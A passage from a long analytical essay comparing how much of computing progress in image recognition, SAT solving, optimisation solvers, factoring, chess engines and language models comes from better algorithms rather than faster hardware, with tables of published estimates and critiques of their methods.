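The figures also seem to follow from the fitted equation rather than from separate measurements. With the published coefficients and AlexNet's number of images, the equation gives halving times of 7.6, 7.4, 6.6 and 5.0 months for the first four targets from 2012 to 2019. A target of 88% is above the ceiling, which rises from 85.6% in 2012 to only 87.2% in 2019. Close to the ceiling, a tiny improvement in effective data greatly reduces the compute needed. A halving time of 0.7 months would mean a gain of about 250,000-fold a year, which can't be a realistic pace of research.

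Hernandez and Brown had worried about the same problem and were surprised that the halving times for training compute were so similar at their two targets, 16 and 17 months. The compute needed to run a trained network also fell at similar rates, halving every 15 months at AlexNet's accuracy and every 13 months at ResNet-50's. However, if the figures on OpenAI's page are right, the training compute for ResNet-50's accuracy halved about every 12 or 13 months, which would mean that progress was somewhat faster at the harder target, as the equation predicts.

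Fitting one equation to all the results avoids the need to choose a target. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) describes this as, in effect, averaging over targets. But the method needs a lot of data, which is rarely available, and it assumes a particular scaling law, which is unlikely to be exactly right.

### Nine months or sixteen?

The two estimates don't formally conflict, because 16 months lies well inside the interval of 4 to 25 months. But they imply very different amounts of progress. Over seven years, a nine-month halving time gives a gain about 15 times as large as the 44-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown measured.

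One of Erdil and Besiroglu's two explanations is that AlexNet's accuracy is a low target, which makes progress look slower. Their figures don't support this, because the halving time is still 7.7 months for a target of 60%, slightly below AlexNet's accuracy.

The other explanation is that newer software libraries helped the copies of old networks that Hernandez and Brown trained, hiding some of the progress. This is hard to reconcile with their measure, which counts operations, because a faster library finishes the same operations sooner without changing their number. Faster libraries could, however, affect Erdil and Besiroglu's compute estimates where they calculated compute from training time. If they assumed 30% utilisation for every year while actual utilisation was rising, they would have underestimated the compute of later networks and overestimated algorithmic progress.

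A more likely reason is that the studies measured different things. Hernandez and Brown trained most of their networks with nearly the same settings and did little tuning, so they measured mainly the effect of better network designs. The published results in Erdil and Besiroglu's dataset also reflect better training methods and the tuning each team did on its own network. Some of this is real algorithmic progress that Hernandez and Brown's measurements left out.

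Errors in the compute estimates probably make the difference larger. When an input to a regression is noisy, its estimated effect tends to shrink towards zero. Compute would then appear to matter less than it does, and the regression would attribute some of its effect to the year, because compute grew over time. Both biases make the estimated halving time too short.

The equation also predicts poorly for networks trained with little compute. According to the published coefficients, methods from 2019 should match AlexNet with about 2,000 times less compute than in 2012, or 2.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. That is enough for a single pass through the ImageNet training images with a network that needs 60 million operations per image. ShuffleNet v2 needed more than twice as many operations per image and 20 passes. The dataset contains each paper's best networks, so it probably has few modern ones as inaccurate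 as AlexNet, and the prediction is an extrapolation. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that the equation may be unreliable far from their data. The direct measurement is the better guide to the narrow question of how much less compute it took to match AlexNet.

### How much the year term hides

Erdil and Besiroglu had only about a hundred networks to fit this equation, most of them from the later years, so they couldn't reliably estimate the effect of more data from the results alone. They therefore added priors, which are starting assumptions that pull every coefficient towards zero unless the results clearly support another value. Without priors, about 5% of their random samples gave unrealistic values for the effect of data.

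Several very different sets of coefficients also match the data almost equally well, and a fitting program can stop at any of them because no small change improves the match. A different set came out best in 2% to 5% of the random samples, depending on the exact version of the equation. The usual formulas for standard errors assume a single clear best fit, so the study relies on bootstrapping for its intervals.

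Erdil and Besiroglu would have estimated a separate level of algorithmic efficiency for each year, but their dataset was too small, so they assumed a constant rate of progress. The nine-month figure therefore can't show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down, or whether it came in jumps like those Hernandez and Brown found.

The most serious weakness is that the equation doesn't measure algorithms directly. Anything that improved accuracy over time without adding compute or images counts as algorithmic progress. This includes better network designs, but also more careful tuning and cleaner training images. It would even include choices that raise the score on ImageNet's test images without making a network better at recognising other photographs.

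Using the year in this way also assumes that all networks from the same year have equally good algorithms, apart from random differences. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains why this assumption can bias the result in either direction. If the teams with the best methods also train the largest networks, the regression attributes some of the gain from their methods to compute, and algorithmic progress looks slower than it was. If teams with better methods use less compute because they can win without it, algorithmic progress looks faster than it was.

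The bias can be large. In one of Whitfill's simulations, which used data from language models, the true rate of progress was 45% a year. The regression estimated it at 16.5% when teams with better methods tended to use more training data, and at 93% when they tended to use less. The exact figures depend on how much the simulated teams differed, but the problem applies to almost any estimate that relies on published results. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) also found, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, that for language models, growing compute may explain much of the progress that such regressions credit to the passing of time.

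Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the algorithm themselves. In image recognition, these would take little compute by today's standards. For example, the equation predicts that the methods of 2012 would reach 71% accuracy with 100 times AlexNet's compute. Testing this would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/500 of the compute DeepMind used to train the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

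Newer work has concentrated on language models, and Epoch AI's 2026 list of estimates includes none for image recognition. But in October 2026 Tadepalli still included the ImageNet result among the estimates of efficiency progress used to calculate whether an intelligence explosion is likely.

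## Whether these three fields are typical

SAT solving, Go and image recognition have all had regular competitions, clear scores and many years of steady work. These conditions made progress measurable, and they may also have made it faster, because developers could tell which changes helped. Researchers are less likely to study fields where nobody can tell which program is better, and those fields may progress more slowly. The rates of progress measured in these three fields could therefore be higher than the rate for software in general.

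Grace warned in her 2013 survey that the problems people write about may be those with unusually fast progress, and that some writers have a reason to choose them. She suspects that the 2004 report *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* used fast-improving algorithms to support its argument. Somebody selected the physics simulations in her own survey because their software had improved, and hardware accounts for roughly half of the progress in those simulations.

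She advises treating such estimates as optimistic. For the same reason, she trusts the SAT competitions, which show gains of 5–15% a year, more than Marques-Silva's hand-picked records. An optimistic sample is still useful for judging how fast progress can be.

Competitions don't remove all of the bias, however, because the fields that hold them are not a random sample. Developers also concentrate on whatever the competition scores. Grace's example is voice recognition, where accuracy in one setting is easier to measure than the number of settings a program can handle. Accuracy may therefore improve faster, even if users care more about the range of settings.

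### A survey of 113 algorithm families

A fairer test needs a sample of problems that nobody picked for how much their algorithms had improved. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, drew their sample from 57 textbooks, covering 11 areas of computer science and going back to the 1960s. They identified 113 problems that the textbooks treated as important and used 1,137 research papers to trace the algorithms for each. They call the algorithms for one problem a family, and the family for sorting by comparison, for example, has 18 algorithms.

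About half of the families improved little or not at all. Some had probably reached the theoretical minimum number of steps, while others had received little attention or remained too hard for any known method. But 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because an early method needed exponentially many steps and a later one did not.

For the whole sample, the comparison with hardware depends on the size of the problem:

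| Problem size (items) | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Only about half of the families improved much, so the 30% that overtake hardware at a million items are roughly three fifths of that half. But the median family overtakes hardware only at about a trillion items.

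Sherry and Thompson measured hardware progress with SPECInt, a standard test of processor speed. The Computing Community Consortium (2024), a group that promotes computing research in the United States, reports from a similar comparison that hardware improved about 30,000-fold over 30 years, or 41% a year, the same pace as Moore's law.

### Why larger problems show larger gains

As in the earlier quicksort example, replacing a method that needs about n² steps with one that needs about n × log₂ n helps more on larger problems. A program that looks for duplicates in a list of n names makes this saving if it sorts the list, which puts duplicates next to each other, instead of comparing every name with every other. The gain is

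n² / (n × log₂ n) = n / log₂ n

The bottom of this fraction grows very slowly, so the gain rises almost in proportion to the length of the list. The last column assumes that programmers took 40 years to get from the slow method to the fast one:

| Names | Steps, old method | Steps, new method | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100-fold | 12% |
| 1 million | 10¹² | 20 million | 50,000-fold | 31% |
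| 1 billion | 10¹⁸ | 30 billion | 33-million-fold | 54% |

Moore's law gives about a million-fold gain in 40 years, or 41% a year. The same discovery therefore gives a smaller gain than 40 years of hardware progress for a million names and a larger one for a billion. The two gains are equal at about 26 million names.

The largest gains can be misleading because they are measured from a starting point that nobody would have used in practice. The algorithms in one of the families find the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum in a list. The original method of 1977 needed about n³ steps, and by 1982 Joseph Kadane had reduced this to about n. For a million numbers, that is a trillion-fold gain. But the original method would have needed 10¹⁸ steps, or about 30 years at a billion steps per second, so no user ever saw a program become a trillion times faster. The family also stopped improving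 in 1982, since any method has to read all n numbers.

These calculations ignore constant factors, so a method that needs 4n steps counts the same as one that needs n. This would exaggerate progress if newer methods had larger constants. Sherry and Thompson checked by counting the actual steps for 65% of the families and found almost the same gains. The theoretically fastest methods for multiplying large tables of numbers are an exception, because their constants are so large that nobody uses them.

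The survey is less informative about the three fields themselves. It covers only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, which excludes Go programs and image recognisers. It also judges each algorithm by its worst case, and Sherry and Thompson count a change from one exponential method to another as no improvement. Both DPLL and CDCL can need exponentially many steps on some formulas, so the move to CDCL would not count, even though it made SAT solvers much faster in practice. Some of the families that appear not to have improved may also have become much faster on the problems people actually solve.

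### Linear and mixed-integer programs

The US president's science advisers based their 2010 claim about algorithms on progress in linear solvers. Sherry and Thompson criticise this evidence as a single example. Linear solvers handle linear programs, which are problems of finding the quantities that give the highest profit or lowest cost within certain limits. A bakery might use one to decide how much bread and cake to make from a limited supply of flour and oven time. The profit or cost, and each amount that is limited, must be a weighted sum of the quantities.

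In a mixed-integer program, some quantities, such as the number of delivery vans, must be whole numbers. The solver starts by ignoring this rule. If the best answer is 2.5 vans, it splits the problem into one version with at most two vans and another with at least three. It solves each as a linear program and splits again where necessary. The number of subproblems can grow exponentially.

Robert Bixby, who headed a company that sells solvers, produced the best-known figures. For linear programs, he found that algorithms and machines had each become about 1,000 times faster between the late 1980s and 2001. For mixed-integer programs, he put the gain over 20 years at about 500,000-fold from algorithms and 1,500-fold from hardware. The algorithmic gain is almost one doubling a year, in line with the rate in Grace's survey.

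*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, by Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), reports a much smaller gain. For each problem, they ran the fastest solver from around 2001 and the fastest from around 2020 on the same modern computer. To measure hardware progress, they ran one old solver on both a Pentium III and the modern computer.

| | Gain from algorithms | Gain from hardware | Combined gain | Algorithms' share, in doublings |
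|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 9-fold | 20-fold | 180-fold | 42% |
| Mixed-integer programs | 50-fold | 20-fold | 1,000-fold | 57% |

These shares are close to the result of the time leap challenge for SAT solvers, where algorithms and hardware each contributed about half. They probably overstate the contribution of algorithms slightly. The new solvers could use up to eight processor cores and most of the old ones only one, so part of the gain from extra cores counts as algorithmic progress.

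Mixed-integer solvers improved more than linear solvers because there was more work they could avoid. The theory of linear programming changed little in this period, and linear solvers gained mainly from better preprocessing and faster arithmetic on tables that are mostly zeros. Mixed-integer solvers benefit from these improvements too, and they can also reduce the number of subproblems by adding constraints that rule out fractional answers, detecting symmetries and finding good solutions early.

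The speedup differed widely between two of the test problems. On bell5, the number of subproblems fell from 687,056 to 915, and the new solver on the new computer was 13,700 times as fast as the old solver on the Pentium III. On mas76, the number of subproblems fell only from 467,454 to 192,719, and the speedup was 57-fold. If faster hardware contributed 20-fold in both cases, the solvers improved about 700-fold on bell5 and only about threefold on mas76.

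### Why one study found 50-fold and another 500,000-fold

The 50-fold gain covers only the 105 of 339 problems that both generations of solvers could finish within a day. For 149 of the 240 problems in the newest collection, no old solver could finish in that time, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds. Koch and colleagues consider this the more impressive result, but they leave it out of the 50-fold figure because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed.

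They measured times to the nearest second and stopped after a day, so the largest speedup they could record on any problem was 86,400-fold, well below 500,000-fold. Bixby's total probably comes from multiplying the gains between successive versions, each measured on problems that were hard at the time. Directly comparing versions released years apart tends to give a smaller figure. When Andrea Lodi compared the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX, a leading commercial solver, on 1,734 problems, the average speedup was 68-fold.

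The measured speedup depends heavily on how much time is assigned to unsolved problems. With the same solvers and problems, Koch and colleagues get a 37-fold speedup if each unsolved problem counts as taking the full time limit of one hour, and a 335-fold speedup if the limit is 24 hours. If each counts as taking 100 times the 24-hour limit, the speedup rises to 8,125-fold.

The measured speedup also depends on the period. CPLEX became about 12 times as fast on mixed-integer problems between its 1997 and 2002 versions, but only 4.7 times as fast over the next ten years. Koch and colleagues therefore missed much of the fast progress of the 1990s in their comparison. They also used the best of several old solvers for each problem, which is a harder standard to beat than an old version of one product.

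Bixby's company had an interest in showing fast progress, but the later study isn't fully independent either, because Timo Berthold works for the company that sells Xpress, one of the solvers compared. Developers had also tuned their newer solvers to the test problems. The 50-fold figure is still the better estimate for problems that people could already solve in 2001, but it is of little use for judging progress on problems they couldn't solve then.

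### Factoring and the records of 2026

Factoring means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number. The security of RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on this being hard. Since 1991, researchers have tested their methods on a published list of RSA numbers. Grace found that the largest number factored had grown by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, while the computing power used had grown 10,000-fold. She couldn't tell how much of that increase in computing power came from faster machines and how much from using more of them, though Moore's law alone would give about 1,000-fold.

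Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the Difficulty of Factorization and Discrete Logarithm*, show how to separate the causes. They set a record for discrete logarithms, a related problem, using the same general method that holds the factoring records, the number field sieve. Its slowest step, sieving, searches for billions of numbers that split into small primes. By their estimate, the new problem was 2.25 times as hard as the record problem of 2016. Sieving had then taken about 4,000 core-years, meaning years of work by a single processor core. They tested their own code on the same type of processor and found that the harder problem would need only 3,100:

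efficiency factor = 2.25 × 4,000 / 3,100 = 2.9

Over about three years, this gain amounts to a halving time of two years, the same pace as Moore's law. It came from carefully chosen settings and from ideas that specialists already knew. The 2.25 is the weakest part of this estimate, because it comes from a formula that Boudot and colleagues describe as inaccurate. They didn't attempt a similar comparison with the factoring record of 2009, because so much had changed in between.

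The latest factoring records are harder to interpret. In 2020 an international team factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number, in 2,700 core-years, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 in September 2026. He used no new algorithm, according to *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* on the technology site Root.cz. AI agents helped him adapt CADO-NFS, the program behind the 2020 record, to run on GPUs. The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, and Lu estimates that sieving cost a tenth as much as with the best previously public methods.

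Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the 2020 team, told Scientific American for *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that he had expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation as RSA-250. That would be about 8,100 core-years, whereas Lu used 13.4 GPU-years. By that estimate, each GPU did the work of about 600 of the older cores, but this ratio reflects both the speed of the chips and the quality of the new code. Separating the two would require running an earlier GPU program on the same chips.

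Like AlexNet's GPU code, Lu's work counts as a software gain when measured by running time but not when measured by the number of operations. Sherry and Thompson explicitly exclude adaptations to GPUs.

Later in September, Steve Weis of the AI company Anthropic factored RSA-896, which has 896 binary digits (270 decimal digits). According to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026), he had help from Anthropic's model Claude and used up to 2,048 graphics chips. The record thus grew by 20 decimal digits in six and a half years, with all of the growth in a single month. That averages about three digits a year, which is slower than in Grace's period.

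An algorithm can also improve in theory without any practical gain. In November 2026 Google published a paper in which its AI system Cogentic presents a new limit on the expected time that factoring takes. If the proof is correct, the limit improves on a result from 1992, according to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026). Google had not yet released the files that would let others check the proof by computer. Leaving out smaller terms, both limits on the number of steps for a number N have the form

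exp(c × (ln N)ᵃ × (ln ln N)¹⁻ᵃ)

The old limit has a = 1/2 and c = 1, and the new one has a = 1/3 and c = 105. The smaller a makes the new limit lower, but only for numbers with more than about 18 trillion digits. For the 2,048-bit numbers in common use, the formula gives about 10⁴⁴ steps with the old values and 10¹⁹²⁰ with the new ones. The number field sieve is already much faster in practice, although nobody has proved that it always will be.

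### The fields compared

SAT solving looks fairly typical when progress is measured as yearly gains in speed or efficiency. SAT solvers became 5–18% faster each year in Grace's competition data, compared with yearly gains of 12% for linear programs, 22% for mixed-integer programs and 15% for the median textbook family at a million items. Progress looks less typical in image recognition, where the efficiency of matching AlexNet grew by 72% a year. Go can't be compared this way because its long-term record is measured in stones.

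The table lists the main results. Its rows use different measures, so a larger number doesn't necessarily mean faster progress.

| Field | Measure | Period | Algorithmic gain | Hardware gain | Design of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solving | Running time | 2007–2011 | 5–15% less time a year | Nearly constant | Repeated competition problems |
| SAT solving | Formulas solved, out of 200 | Solvers 2003–2019, computers 1999–2019 | 51 more from new solvers alone | 49 more from a new computer alone | Old and new solvers on old and new computers |
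| Go, mostly before neural networks | Strength against people | Three decades to 2013 | About half a stone a year | About half a stone a year | Estimated hardware gain subtracted from the total |
| Go, with neural networks | Training compute to surpass ELF OpenGo | 2019 | 50-fold | Held constant | Two programs trained on the same type of GPU |
| Image recognition | Training compute to match AlexNet | 2012–2019 | 44-fold | 11-fold, from Moore's law | Networks retrained to the same accuracy |
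| Image recognition | Top-1 accuracy | 2012–2022 | Compute needed halves every 9 months | Not separated from larger budgets | Equation fitted to published results |
| Textbook algorithms | Worst-case steps for a million items | 1940–2019 | 15% a year (median) | About 41% a year | Survey of 110 families with comparable data |
| Linear programs | Running time | 1987–2001 | 1,000-fold | 1,000-fold | Versions of one company's solver |
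| Linear programs | Running time | About 2001–2020 | 9-fold | 20-fold | Best old and new solvers on one computer |
| Mixed-integer programs | Running time | 20 years | 500,000-fold | 1,500-fold | Benchmark by the head of a solver company |
| Mixed-integer programs | Running time | About 2001–2020 | 50-fold | 20-fold | Best old and new solvers on one computer |
| Factoring | Digits in the largest number factored | Two decades to 2013 | Unknown | Unknown; computing power used grew 10,000-fold | List of records |
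| Discrete logarithms | Core-years of sieving | 2016–2019 | 2.9-fold | Held constant | New code on the earlier record's type of processor |
| Physics simulations | Simulation speed | Varies | About half of the total | About half of the total | Cases selected after the fact |

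## Whether algorithmic gains depend on larger computers

Some improvements help a program on any computer. If a programmer finds a way to skip half the steps in every calculation, the program becomes twice as efficient on small problems and on large ones. Other improvements help only above a certain problem size, so they are useless until computers are fast enough to handle problems that large. Their gains are scale-dependent, meaning they grow with the compute available.

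Suppose an old method solves a problem with n items in n² steps. A new method needs 5,000n steps, because it does a lot of preparation for each item. The two cost the same at 5,000 items, and below that size the old method is cheaper. This table shows the largest problem each method can solve with a given number of steps, and how much more efficient the new method is on each of those problems:

| Steps available | Largest problem, old method | Largest problem, new method | Gain on the old method's largest problem | Gain on the new method's largest problem |
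|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 200 | 0.2-fold | 0.04-fold |
| 25 million | 5,000 | 5,000 | none | none |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 2 million | 20-fold | 400-fold |
| 100 trillion | 10 million | 20 billion | 2,000-fold | 4-million-fold |

With a million steps, the new method is worse than the old one, and anyone who tested it would probably drop it. With ten billion steps, it is 20 or 400 times as efficient, depending on the problem used for comparison. At the pace of Moore's law, that 10,000-fold increase in computing takes about 27 years. A history of the field would credit the whole gain to a better algorithm, even though none of it was available on the earlier computers.

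Two results may show algorithmic gains that depend on larger computers. Karpathy's miniature vision transformer did worse than a convolutional network of the same size. In the time leap challenge for SAT solvers, half of the original gain appeared only when new solvers ran on a new computer, although the time limit could also have produced that result.

### Christiano's question about chess

Chess allows a more direct test, because old chess programs still run and Elo ratings cover decades of play. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and better adaptation of software to bigger computers. Christiano wanted to know how fast software might improve if research on it expanded enormously, and for that purpose gains from adaptation shouldn't count as pure software progress.

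Christiano proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one. The first runs the old engine on a computer of its own time and measures how little compute the new engine needs to beat it. This shows the improvement at the job the old engine was built for. The second runs the new engine on a modern computer and measures how much more compute the old engine needs to catch up. This result also includes the new engine's adaptation to modern computers. For illustration, he supposed that the new engine might need 1% of the old computer's compute, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new computer's. Ordinary estimates of software progress would then fall between 100-fold and 10,000-fold.

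He offered up to $10,000 for a clean version of the experiment and suggested Fritz, the 1995 world computer champion, as the old engine. The experiment had to use the same amount of memory as the old machine. He also wanted to exclude opening books, endgame tables and learned rules of thumb if producing them had taken more compute than the old engine's developers could have obtained.

### A modern engine on 1990s hardware

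One half of the experiment already existed. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, had Stockfish 8, a leading engine from 2016, play against a copy of itself with half the thinking time, then repeated this with less and less time. Twelve halvings took it from 17.5 million positions per move to about 4,300:

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating | Points lost | Average per halving |
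|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 3,302 to 3,205 | 97 | 24 |
| 1.1 million to 68,000 | 3,205 to 2,802 | 403 | 101 |
| 68,000 to 4,300 | 2,802 to 1,903 | 899 | 225 |

Hippke then looked up how many positions Stockfish 8 could examine on home computers of different years. He estimated that it would have played at the level of world champion Garry Kasparov on a PC from 1997, when IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him. The engines actually available for PCs didn't reach that level until about 2006, when PCs were much faster.

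A good part of the progress in chess software was therefore not adaptation to faster computers. An engine written for the computers of 2016 was still about nine years ahead on a computer from 1997. The true lead may be longer, because testing Stockfish against itself probably exaggerated how much strength it lost with each halving of search speed, and nobody had tuned it for such slow machines. But Hippke's conversion of search speeds into years could be off by a factor of a few, and an earlier version of his analysis put the lead at about 15 years.

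The flattening curve also makes the same improvement in play look like a far larger efficiency gain on a modern computer than on a slower one. Suppose a better way of judging positions adds 97 Elo points at every speed. At the top of the range, an engine without it would need 16 times as much compute to make up the difference. At the bottom, where one doubling of compute adds 335 points, it would need only 22% more.

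### An old engine on modern hardware

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke ran Rebel 6 on new hardware against Stockfish. Rebel 6 came from a series that had won a world computer championship in 1992. It lost all 1,000 games, a result too one-sided to measure the gap in strength. Based on the published ratings, Hippke expected about one draw in 2,200 games.

He settled for a shorter comparison, between Stockfish 3 (2013) and Stockfish 13 (2021). The old version needed 32 times as much compute to match the new one. Over the same eight years, good home processors became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish. That is five doublings from software and about three from hardware, so software accounts for about 63% of the doublings.

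Hardware's share of the gain in Elo points depends on which ratings are used. The eightfold faster hardware closed 189 points of the gap between the versions. That gap is 379 points on an independent list that compares many engines, so hardware explains half of it. In the Stockfish team's own tests, which match new versions against old ones, the gap is 631 points, so hardware explains 30%. Hippke concludes that algorithms account for 50–70%, though he tested only games of 30 seconds or less.

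Another problem with the factor of 32 is that it counts only thinking time. Since version 12, Stockfish has judged positions with a small neural network that its developers trained in advance, and that training is the kind of help from large computers that Christiano wanted to exclude.

Over a slightly longer period, the software gain may be even larger. In *Software vs hardware* (2022), a thread on a computer chess forum, a Stockfish developer known as Vondele estimated that a top computer running Stockfish 2 in 2010 would take 4,000 times as long to complete an analysis as a top computer running Stockfish 14.1 in 2022. He attributed a factor of 400 to software and 10 to hardware, so software accounts for 72% of the gain when measured in doublings of speed.

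Both comparisons are versions of Christiano's second match, so they include whatever the new engines gained by adapting to bigger machines. Larger memories may also have made some of the newer software possible. In *The future of computer chess*, Czub suggests finding out how much of the progress is algorithmic by trying to beat Mephisto Nigel Short, an old chess computer, using the same 5 MHz processor and tiny memory.

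### Why other studies credit hardware with more

Over longer periods, hardware contributes more than algorithms. Thompson and colleagues, who also traced Go programs, traced chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Strength rose by 37.6 Elo points a year, and the computing power used grew by 38% a year. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points, and differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in strength. At that rate, the annual growth in computing power accounts for about 34 points a year, or 90% of the total. As with Go, this estimate credits computing power with any software improvements made over the same period.

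In 2010 Bob Hyatt, who wrote the chess engine Crafty, ran his latest version against the one from 1995 on the same machine, and the new version was 360 rating points stronger. *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, a post on the blog brainwagon, compares this with a roughly 1,000-fold increase in processor speed, which added about 800 points. That gives software about a third of the total gain. Tom Adamczewski's 2022 study of computer chess, which Erdil and Besiroglu cite, similarly found that hardware contributed about twice as much as software.

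| Comparison | Period | Software's share | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues | 1957–2019 | 10% | Elo points |
| Hyatt's Crafty | 1995–2010 | 31% | Elo points |
| Hippke's Stockfish test | 2013–2021 | 50–70% | Elo points |
| Vondele's estimate | 2010–2022 | 72% | Doublings of speed |

The estimates disagree partly because they cover different periods. Processors became about 1,000 times faster in Hyatt's comparison but only eight to ten times faster in the two recent ones, so hardware had less to contribute in those. Most of the rest of the disagreement arises because the hardware figure for Crafty assumes about 80 points per doubling, whereas in Hippke's table Stockfish 8 gained only 14 to 35 points from each doubling above a million positions per move. "Twice as much from hardware" is therefore a fair summary of one period of computer chess, and I would not expect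 it to hold for another.

One commenter on Christiano's post objected that the design fails for engines with neural networks. KataGo, a Go program, plays at 5 dan on one processor core with a single playout per move, a level that older programs couldn't reach on large clusters. In a match, this looks like an enormous software gain. But nobody could have trained such a network on the computers of 20 years earlier, so the commenter credits the hardware. Hippke replied that Leela, a chess engine with a neural network, gains strength from extra compute in much the same way as traditional engines. It does slightly better than they do with a lot of compute and worse with little, as expected if the gain depends on scale.

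### Small gains in small language models

The range of compute is much wider for language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated from published results that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which algorithms these were. They trained small models with and without particular techniques and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. These are their results for a transformer (the design behind current language models) with 3.6 million weights:

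| Newer technique | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising values before each block of layers instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent to adjust the weights | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a different formula for a unit's output | 1.17-fold |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05-fold |

The gains were even smaller in combination. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made since 2017 gives a factor of 3.55, but undoing all four at once lost only a factor of 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in the car it was made for, so swapping parts one at a time exaggerates how much each one matters.

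Together, all the tested changes, including the move from an older design to transformers, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for better training data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and networks that use only some of their weights at a time raises this to about 76 times. A factor of 290 remains unexplained.

### An advantage that grows with compute

Most of the missing factor may come from the older design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM reads a text in order and carries forward a running summary of fixed size. A transformer can look back at every earlier word directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each, where C is the training compute in FLOP:

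LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The transformer's larger exponent makes its loss fall faster as compute grows. To match an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, a transformer needs about one-seventh as much compute, and this advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. By these formulas, the two curves cross at around 10¹³ FLOP, below which the LSTM would have the lower loss. That crossing point is rough, because it is far below the runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP and above to which the curves were fitted.

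The newer transformer techniques behaved differently. A transformer without them improved with compute at almost the same rate, so their small gain stayed small.

Another scale-dependent change was how developers divided compute between a larger network and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of it into the network. With 100 times as much compute, their formula makes the network 29 times as large and uses 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found, in work on a model called Chinchilla, that the two should grow about equally. Following the older advice wastes little compute on small models, but the waste grows with model size.

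Extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the gains since 2012 are:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better division between network and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one modern GPU can do in a few minutes, the total gain from algorithms could be only about 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues note that this is less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives in ten years. Over the full 11 years, Moore's law would give about 45-fold, so the shortfall is slightly larger than they state. The same algorithms therefore add much more than hardware does for a company with a large budget, but less than hardware for a student with a small one.

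A rate of algorithmic progress therefore has to be stated relative to a reference method. In a hypothetical series of transformers that use only some of their weights at a time, each model is trained with more compute than the last, but the algorithm stays the same. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

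The largest models in these experiments had 29 million weights, and the final runs took three days on eight GPUs. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls the extrapolation to large compute budgets heroic because it spans about five orders of magnitude. The transformer's advantage might grow faster or slower at untested sizes.

Gundlach and colleagues' own checks show that the total gain is sensitive to the slopes. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller, with the curves held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be anything from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. In all their checks, however, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain. Epoch AI, working from an earlier version of the study, quotes a gain of over 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP, which would have explained the whole of the original estimate. The current figure, at a smaller budget, leaves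 a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and published very little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also improve faster with compute than LSTMs in modelling speech, but several other studies found that changing a model's design hardly affects the rate of improvement.

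Ho's main alternative explanation is better training data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often artificial text, and a small model trained on a larger one's output can need far less compute. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute that went into the teacher. Ho also notes that language models improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain. He thinks both causes matter but isn't sure that together they account for the measured total. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on data, so their study can't rule out his explanation.

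### Faster computers as a way to find better algorithms

Hardware can also help researchers improve algorithms, because they use computers to test ideas. But an improvement found with a great deal of compute may still work well on a small machine.

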